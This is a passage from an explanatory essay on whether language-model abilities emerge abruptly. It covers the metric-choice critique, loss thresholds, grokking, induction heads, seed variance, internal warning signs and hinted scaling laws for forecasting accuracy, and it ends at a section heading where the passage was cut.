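The average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table shows the results of both formulas for ten-digit answers.

| Each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
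|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each digit from 50 to 80 per cent removes three of the five errors in a typical answer, but increases the share of perfect answers by only 11 percentage points. Raising it from 80 to 99 per cent removes fewer errors but increases that share by 79 points.

A regular scaling law can produce the same shape. Suppose that every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on each digit, starting from 0.8. The share of perfect ten-digit answers then rises from 0.03 per cent to 1.8, 14, 37 and 61 per cent. Someone who had seen only the first two models might conclude that such models could not do the task, although the loss had halved as expected.

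Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half the digits right produces about one perfect answer in a thousand, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero. Widely spaced model sizes exaggerate it too. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a chart with no points between them can't show whether the rise was sudden.

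The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much the metric contributed to the jump in GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums. If the answers have four digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to accuracy of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent on each digit. The improvement is still large, but the ability no longer seems to appear from nothing.

### Testing the explanation

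To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact accuracy, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. Under edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact accuracy. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly in line with p^L.

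"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which metrics showed the jumps reported on BIG-Bench. It first used a score that BIG-Bench's developers had devised to flag sudden improvements. The score divides the total rise across model sizes by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Five models scoring 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 get a value of 4, because the total rise is 40 and each step is 10. Models scoring 10, 11, 10, 11 and 50 get a value of 40, because the typical step is only 1. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence by this measure.

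Because a high value only suggests emergence, they also used Wei's hand-labelled list. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases appeared under either exact string match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, or multiple choice grade, which gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it depends partly on how many tests use those metrics. The evidence is stronger because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other metrics.

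Chance may also explain some cases. With enough combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will show a jump by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families) multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some accidental jumps.

The vision experiments tested whether a metric could create a jump where nobody had reported one. In one, small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. But when the measure was the share of images with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump, but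 not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more careful, saying that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

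### When only the whole answer counts

One reply is that people usually need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. A model that gives ten-digit answers with 90 per cent accuracy per digit gets nearly two in three wrong, and few people would rely on it. At 99 per cent it gets one in ten wrong. This is a small improvement when measured by edit distance, but it may decide whether the model is worth having. Havlík makes the related point that a different metric would not change whether a model has acquired an ability.

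The reply is right about usefulness, and the same reasoning applies to harmful tasks that succeed only if every step does. But it doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable. A developer who measures small models' accuracy on single digits can estimate when whole answers will become reliable, even though that reliability rises sharply for users.

Forecasting whole-answer accuracy from per-digit accuracy is harder than the formula suggests, because errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong together. If per-digit accuracy averages 90 per cent, whole-answer accuracy could be as high as 90 per cent, if all the errors fell in the same tenth of the answers, or as low as zero, if every answer contained exactly one error. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and claim only that the approximation matches the shape of the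 published curves. A developer would have to check how errors cluster before relying on the formula.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pose a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

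Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with its Chinese translation.

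A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size because, when the amount of text is fixed, larger models have lower loss, so some size will just reach a loss of 2.2. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, a loss of 2.2 requires about 6.6 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, but only about 1.5 billion with 1.4 trillion tokens. These sizes are only illustrative, because Du and colleagues used a different corpus and losses on different corpora are not comparable. Du and colleagues nevertheless propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

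To answer the metric critique, they rescored the two exam tests with two continuous measures. The first was the probability the model gave to the right option, which also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to argue that LaMDA's apparently sudden improvements on multiple-choice tasks were smooth.

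Du and colleagues object that a Brier score can improve before a model does better than chance at picking the right answer. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100 per cent scores 0 when that option is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent always scores 0.75, because the right option contributes 0.75² and each of the three wrong ones 0.25².

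A model can halve its score by spreading its probabilities evenly, even though it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the threshold remains by that standard. They also suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored.

So a strict metric can create a jump, but a continuous one can also hide a threshold. Another team had found smooth progress on BIG-Bench by measuring the probability models gave the correct option. Du and colleagues reply that wrong options can become more probable at the same time, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong options may diverge only late in training.

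Their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. They applied continuous measures only to the two exam tests. The metric critique is most plausible for exact-match scores on answers that take several steps, and those are the only scores they report for the mathematics problems. Scores also climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The experiment supports the claims that some abilities are absent up to a point and that extrapolation would miss them, but it doesn't show that they arrive all at once.

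### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2024. They attributed many of the reported abilities to in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Many of the original tests supplied such examples. If they are right, models may gain one general skill as they get larger that raises their scores on dozens of tests, and a long list of emergent abilities would contain far fewer separate surprises. It would still be unclear why small models make so little use of the examples.

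The results of Du and colleagues allow a partial check of this explanation. All four tests with a threshold included examples in the prompt, and all four tests without examples improved smoothly, as expected. But four other tests with examples also improved smoothly, so examples alone do not produce a threshold. Difficulty could explain the pattern equally well. In the tests without examples, models chose a plausible continuation or worked out what a pronoun referred to, while the tests with a threshold consisted of exam questions and mathematics problems. Scores could also have risen because models practised on tasks that resemble the tests.

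### Positions since 2025

Some researchers have looked for jumps that the choice of metric could not explain. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. No change of metric would let a shallower model solve it. This refutes the claim that every emergent ability is a mirage, but the task was specially designed, and anyone who knows the required number of layers can predict when the ability becomes possible.

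Ordinary tasks might have similar thresholds if they depend on several separate skills. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that networks learn language in discrete pieces and that larger networks learn more of them. A model could then not do a task that needs five pieces until it had learned all five. Schaeffer and colleagues call the idea interesting and accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A strict pass mark cannot explain these breaks, but they are evidence only of a change in small models, not of a new ability in large ones.

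Others think researchers should judge emergence by the mechanisms inside a model rather than by its test curves. Berti and colleagues adopt a criterion that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed in 2025, under which an ability is emergent if a compact internal mechanism explains it well enough to predict the behaviour without the individual parameters. Physicists can similarly predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. To test whether an ability meets the criterion, researchers would have to find the mechanism, alter it and see whether the ability changed. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

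The criterion is closer to Anderson's idea than a jump on a chart is, but it is less useful for detection. A model might perform a dangerous task by recombining what it had read, without any compact mechanism for the task. The ability would not be emergent under this definition, but a safety team would still need to know about it.

Havlík also rejects definitions based on the shape of a curve, for a different reason. He argues that if developers had only built very large models, nobody could say which abilities small models lacked, but the abilities would still have arisen somehow. He regards them as emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons, and the only way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. To show how sensitive networks are, he cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as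 much as replacing all the initial weights.

That sensitivity doesn't imply that abilities are unpredictable. Two runs can end with entirely different parameters and almost the same loss, which is why scaling laws work. Havlík's definition also covers nearly everything a neural network does, including recognising cats, so it cannot distinguish the abilities that might surprise a developer.

The disagreement now appears in the general literature. *Emergence* (2025), a review of fields from physics to computer science, presents the definition by Wei and colleagues as a way to make the "phase transition" metaphor rigorous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same definition but adds that researchers dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly.

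### What the critique removes

The critique most weakens the claim that abilities emerge sharply. For arithmetic and other tasks with exact answers, steady improvement in the model explains most of the apparent jump, although the change in usefulness can still be abrupt. The evidence from exam questions doesn't support the claim either, because scores on them rose gradually after the threshold.

New abilities are still partly unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that finer measurements could have revealed progress in arithmetic, but they did so after everyone knew that large models could add. Their result doesn't establish whether developers can forecast new abilities. On the exam tests, even continuous measures showed no improvement in models with a loss above about 2.2, so a forecaster extrapolating from those models would have missed the improvement that came at lower loss.

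Whether smaller models lack an ability depends on the task. The smallest GPT-3 models could do a little arithmetic, but only a test with enough questions revealed it. On the exam tests and the retrieval task, however, the weaker models did no better than guessing or could not solve the problem.

Even if the critique is right, developers never intended many of these abilities, and the detection argument depends on this property more than on the others. Somebody had already written a test for every ability in the dispute over metrics. Better scoring can give earlier warning of those abilities, but it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 with extra training for fantasy role-play. Players discovered that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

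## Abrupt learning during training

Most of the charts in the dispute over metrics compare finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also look for sudden changes in a single model by comparing its checkpoints, the copies saved during training. If the loss or the model's inner workings change abruptly, a strict pass mark can't be the cause.

### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

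*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs" the first time and makes "Dursley" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do it. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token, and the second uses this information to find the right place to copy from.

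To measure how much models gain from context, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there, which means the models gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had its only bump. Some predictions got worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", to which the models now gave a lower probability.

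The evidence that induction heads caused the gain is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could form these heads, one-layer models showed the gain too. When they removed the heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. For their larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence is mainly correlational. Nearly all the models were also trained on the same text in the same order, so their shared timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

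### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a model can memorise its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The model trained on half of the entries and got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. It got very few of the other half right until step 100,000, and took almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

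Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during training before the abrupt improvement. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. The trained network represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, using five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

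They then applied two measures to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has only memorised the examples, so a rise in excluded loss means that the network has begun to rely on rotation.

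For the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised the training answers. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers. This drop showed up even on a continuous measure, but the mechanism behind it had grown gradually for thousands of passes. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente describe new abilities as both abrupt and gradual, which fits this case well.

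But grokking depends heavily on the training set-up. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose closer together when the model was trained on more of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

### The same model with different seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums and others, identical except for the seed, doing badly. No one-layer model succeeded, however wide it was. Above a minimum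 size some runs succeeded, and the proportion grew steadily with size.

Suppose ten models of the same size differ only in their random seeds, and three learn a task perfectly while seven fail completely. Their average score is 30 per cent, but no model scores close to that. The table extends the example to other sizes.

| Model size | Seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
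| Small | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0% |
| Medium | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0% |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 60% | 100% |
| Very large | 9 of 10 | 90% | 100% |

The average score climbs steadily with model size, while the most common score jumps from zero to perfect between the medium and large models. Developers can usually afford to train only one model of each size, so they see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck. Small trial runs can mislead in the same way. If 30 per cent of seeds succeed, three trial runs will all fail about a third of the time.

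Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides of the older dispute. The clusters remained when they replaced exact accuracy with a continuous error based on the worst-predicted token, so the metric didn't create them. But the size at which performance jumps in a single series of models isn't a fixed threshold, since some smaller models could already do the task.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Retraining large models dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further with 80 seeds. After training on news mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other did about as well as guessing or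 better. All the larger models reached the level of guessing. The loss on MMLU also split, but much of the difference between the groups came from learning the answer format, which is only a modest ability.

### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

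They tested four simple abilities: copying a string from earlier in the prompt, completing a word that had occurred before, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt, and the model passed if it gave the right next token the highest probability. For each model that passed at the end of training, they searched for the first checkpoint that passed. They tested the middle checkpoint, moved to the earlier half if it passed or the later half if it failed, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

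All twenty models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between models of the same size trained with different seeds. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the first checkpoint that passed into the failing one just before it. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt, replaced one head's attention pattern in the failing checkpoint with the pattern from the passing one, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 with the largest effect, leaving out heads that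 had merely shifted their attention towards the first token. Transplanting these 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier checkpoint showed the ability before acquiring it in training, and several heads contributed.

So the rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention pattern when given one. This is less surprising for copying than it might be for other tasks, because a pattern that points to the right earlier token supplies most of the answer. "Early" also means at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. The transplant requires the later checkpoint, so the experiment can explain the jump but can't be used to forecast it.

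Artificial tasks suggest why models find such patterns hard to learn. In one, the model had to say whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 16, were 1. There are 560 possible sets of three bits, and a model that attends to only two of the right ones can't do better than guessing, because the third can reverse the answer. Getting closer to the right set therefore barely lowers the loss, which would explain long plateaus followed by sudden drops. When the task used eight of the 16 bits, there were 12,870 possible sets, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues guided its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Models with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately. This may be why larger language models acquire abilities earlier.

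Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their use of single prompts is another limitation. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so a test with hundreds of questions would probably show a more gradual rise than any one prompt does. In the largest models, the important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent by chance. This is evidence that the prompts share a mechanism, but it does not show that models learn the whole task at once.

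### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Michaud and others suggest that networks learn in discrete pieces. If so, pre-training loss can still fall smoothly because, as Baherwani and colleagues summarise the idea, the sum of a great many abrupt steps looks smooth.

If a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability it gives to the right token in those places rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the loss on those tokens falls by about 2.9. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a chart. Induction heads are an exception because repeated phrases are so common in text that learning to copy them visibly lowers the average loss.

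The same idea can reproduce the shape of a scaling law. Suppose that a model learns the most useful skills first and that the k-th skill lowers the average loss in proportion to 1/k^1.35. After n skills, the remaining reducible loss is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.35. If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, this gives the A/N^α term of the Chinchilla law, with α = 0.35. Making the model ten times larger reduces this term to about 45 per cent of its original value, even though the model learns each skill in a single jump.

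A smooth curve doesn't prove this account, because gradual learning would produce one too. The evidence for it is the jumps on individual tasks, including numbered lists, which Michaud and colleagues had identified as a discrete skill in Pythia. The account would also explain why seeds matter so little for the average. In the Qwen experiment, the 80 models' training losses formed one smooth cluster, while their MMLU losses were split.

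### How the data change the moment of onset

The training data affect both whether a model learns an ability and when. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the training mixture, nearly all of the smaller Qwen models in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues scored close to zero. At 10 per cent some still did, and above 20 per cent all of them did about as well as guessing or better. Raising the share of these questions improved the odds of success much as using a larger model did. Power and colleagues trained models on part of an arithmetic table. For one such table, when the share used for training was around 25 to 30 per cent, each percentage point they removed made the model take 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise. At that rate, cutting the share from 30 to 25 per cent would make training take five to eight times as long.

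Repetition within a text matters particularly for learning to copy. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small transformers on an artificial language, and trained ten models on a version with all repeated passages removed. None of those ten learned to copy, since copying would never have helped them. In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues developed a theory of how the structure of a task governs the emergence of sparse attention patterns in small transformers.

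Training first on text that isn't language can also change when an ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary web text. These models learned to complete repeated words earlier than models that started with web text, even counting the extra training. The artificial sequences had no consistent effect on numbered lists, and the results are preliminary because the study used only four seeds.

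These findings connect the two obstacles because a developer who changes the data mixture to stretch a short supply of text may also change which abilities the model acquires and when, including abilities nobody is tracking.

### Warning signs inside the model

In the grokking experiment, the internal measures changed thousands of passes before the test loss did. But Nanda and colleagues could define those measures only after analyzing the trained network, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

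Howe tried to use such a sign to forecast when an ability would appear. The head that passes on the previous token has to form before an induction head can work, so its appearance might give advance notice. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, the ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a set strength about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs reached it almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. A threshold in training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of notice. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. Its predicted interval contained the actual onset in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

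The warning sign, a previous-token head, can also give false alarms. Howe designed another language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and the head formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed these false alarms. The head also forms before copying in public models. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the head after a billion tokens but could not yet copy. One small Pythia model later lost part of its induction ability, so abilities may also fade after they appear. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its forecasts concern one ability in very small models.

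These results are encouraging for developers who know what they are looking for within a training run, though forecasting across model sizes is a separate problem. Howe needed to know both the ability and which part of its mechanism forms first. If nobody has thought of an ability, developers won't know which part to monitor. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra have proposed a method that searches smooth loss curves for hidden breakthroughs without targeting a named ability, but someone would still have to work out what the model had learned. Howe also tried a general signal on grokking runs, and it at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training.

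## Predicting an ability before it appears

Howe's forecasts all concerned a single training run. A developer deciding whether to train a much larger model has a harder problem, because the only evidence comes from smaller models that may not have the ability.

### Why loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy

Even the weakest model has a measurable loss. Averaging it over millions of tokens removes most of the noise, so a few small models can show how loss falls with size.

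Developers do have to train those small models well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one good combination, a developer would need to try about 37 at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

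Accuracy on a hard test often shows no trend. If the three smallest models all score zero, the next one might score zero too, or it might score 50 per cent. Scores slightly above zero are not much better, because luck on a few questions can change the forecast from failure to near-mastery. Suppose that accuracy p follows an S-shaped curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to ln(p/(1 − p)). On a test of 1,000 questions, a model trained with 10^19 operations gets one right and a model trained with 10^20 gets three right. Extending the curve to 10^23 operations gives a forecast of 8 per cent. If the second model had got nine right, the forecast would be 87 per cent. Either score could be luck, since a model that gets 0.6 per cent of such questions right on average would get three or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time, and nine or more about as often.

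### How often task forecasts fail

Many researchers forecast a large model's accuracy in two steps. They first predict its loss, then use smaller models to estimate the accuracy that goes with that loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked the second step on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scaling laws for this step usually take the form of a straight line between the score and an exponential function of the loss. The scores fell close to such a line on 18 tasks, or 39 per cent.

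The other 28 tasks failed in several ways. On some, models got worse as their loss improved, or got better and then worse. Others had very noisy scores or no trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply, and only these tasks look like emergence in the sense of Wei and colleagues. The 61 per cent failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how many abilities are emergent.

Some failures also came from how researchers ran their experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores followed a clean law while the other's rose and fell. The teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The other team's models covered a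 wider range of losses, and their results showed a trend. Lourie and colleagues accept that better technique may remove some of these difficulties, so the 39 per cent figure describes practice up to 2025, not a permanent limit.

The text used to measure loss matters too. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, models trained on the web corpus C4 and on RedPajama, another open corpus, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on code, C4 appeared to be a much better training corpus than RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

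When the training data stay the same, loss is a much better guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss had the same abilities even if they differed in size, training settings or design. This agrees with the results of Du and colleagues. But developers have to measure the relation between loss and ability, and they can't measure it at a loss that no model has reached. A developer who replaces scarce human text with rewritten text also changes the training data, and so can't assume that the old relation still holds.

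### Earlier ways of getting a signal

OpenAI made an early public forecast of this kind in its 2023 report on GPT-4, where it predicted the model's success rate on a set of coding problems using results from models trained with far less compute. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried a method that didn't require training a new series of models, which they called observational scaling laws. They inferred a few underlying factors from the benchmark scores of existing public models and used those factors to link compute to performance.

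Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, addressed the problem of zero scores by fine-tuning models on different amounts of data for the task, which can lift a small model's score above zero. They then fitted a law that included the amount of data and gives an estimate for a model with no fine-tuning.

### How hinted scaling laws work

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of changing the model. Their team, at Stanford University, gives small models part of the solution, so that they score above zero, and studies how scores depend on both the amount of help and the size of the model. The procedure has five steps.

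1. Take a benchmark with a worked solution to every problem, and remove the final answer from each solution.
2. Choose a hint level H, from 0 for no help to 1 for the whole remaining solution.
3. Measure the accuracy of each small model at eleven hint levels.
4. Fit one formula to all the results together.
5. Enter the large model's compute and a hint level of zero to get the forecast.

They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of the solution. Masking shows it the whole solution with random words blanked out. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by H and add them to the small model's, so the teacher has more influence as H rises. With logit mixing, H can go well above 1.

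The formula is an S-shaped curve with a floor:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and C is the base-10 logarithm of the compute budget (23 for 10^23 operations) or a similar logarithm of model size. F is the score models get before the ability appears. A and B are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and the three β's set its steepness and position.

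The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect as one unit of hint. In an invented example with β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −36, where the curve runs from 0 to 100 per cent, one unit of hint has the same effect as four tenfold increases in compute.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
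| 10^19 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10^20 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10^21 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 10^22 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10^23 | 18% | 82% | 99% |

A forecaster with only the first three models would learn almost nothing from the column without hints. The other two columns show clearly how fast accuracy rises with compute and how much compute a hint replaces. Those two quantities determine the curve well enough to estimate the 18 per cent at the bottom of the first column. The forecast assumes that the exchange rate between hints and compute stays the same in larger models. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that it was roughly constant in their data, with the largest deviations near the floor.

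### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used Delphi, a series of models built to study scaling, with twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The benchmark was 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Without hints, every model below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent, while the largest scored 25.9 per cent. With half the words of the solution visible, all but the smallest model scored above 7 per cent. The test was whether results from the small models could have been used to predict the largest model's score without hints.

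The table gives the errors in percentage points. The standard method fits an S-shaped curve to the scores without hints.

| Forecast | Error with hints | Error of the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10^23 operations, from models of at most 10^20 | Within 3 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME, from the two smallest models | 3.0 | 88.2 |
| Median over all the model families and benchmarks | 4.3 | 21 |

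The Delphi forecast used models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute. The standard method's error fell only to 12 points when it was given models trained with up to 10^22 operations. A curve fitted to near-zero scores can be badly wrong. For Qwen2.5, the standard method predicted a score of almost 100 per cent on AIME, a mathematics contest, but the true score was 12 per cent.

The best Delphi result depended on a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had the full solution in its prompt. Masking and truncation need no teacher, but each method's forecasts were far off when the target model had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit. One method's forecasts were too low and the other's were too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged them. The average beat the standard method in 17 of 19 comparisons, but the two errors may not cancel for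 other abilities.

The forecasts were also sensitive to luck in training. With up to three seeds at each compute budget, the teacher method's average error on Delphi was 3.3 points over nine sets of small models, compared with 10.2 points with one seed at each budget. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found about seeds. However, the extra training runs mean that forecasts require more compute.

Some ways of making a test easier do not help. If a researcher gives a model the right answer half the time, every model that would otherwise score zero scores 50 per cent, so the scores do not show which model is closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints of this kind can never improve on the original scores. A hint is useful only if a better model can make more use of it. Even good hints have limits. Delphi models below 10^22 operations scored at most 12 per cent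 under truncation when they could see the whole solution except the answer.

They also tried the two-step method using loss. They measured how well each small Delphi model predicted the text of the solutions, extrapolated the trend, and converted the result into accuracy. The forecasts stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the conversion again relied on models that all scored close to zero. A smooth measure can show steady progress, as the critics of emergence argued, but a developer may still be unable to tell from it when a model will start getting answers right.

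### What the forecaster must already have

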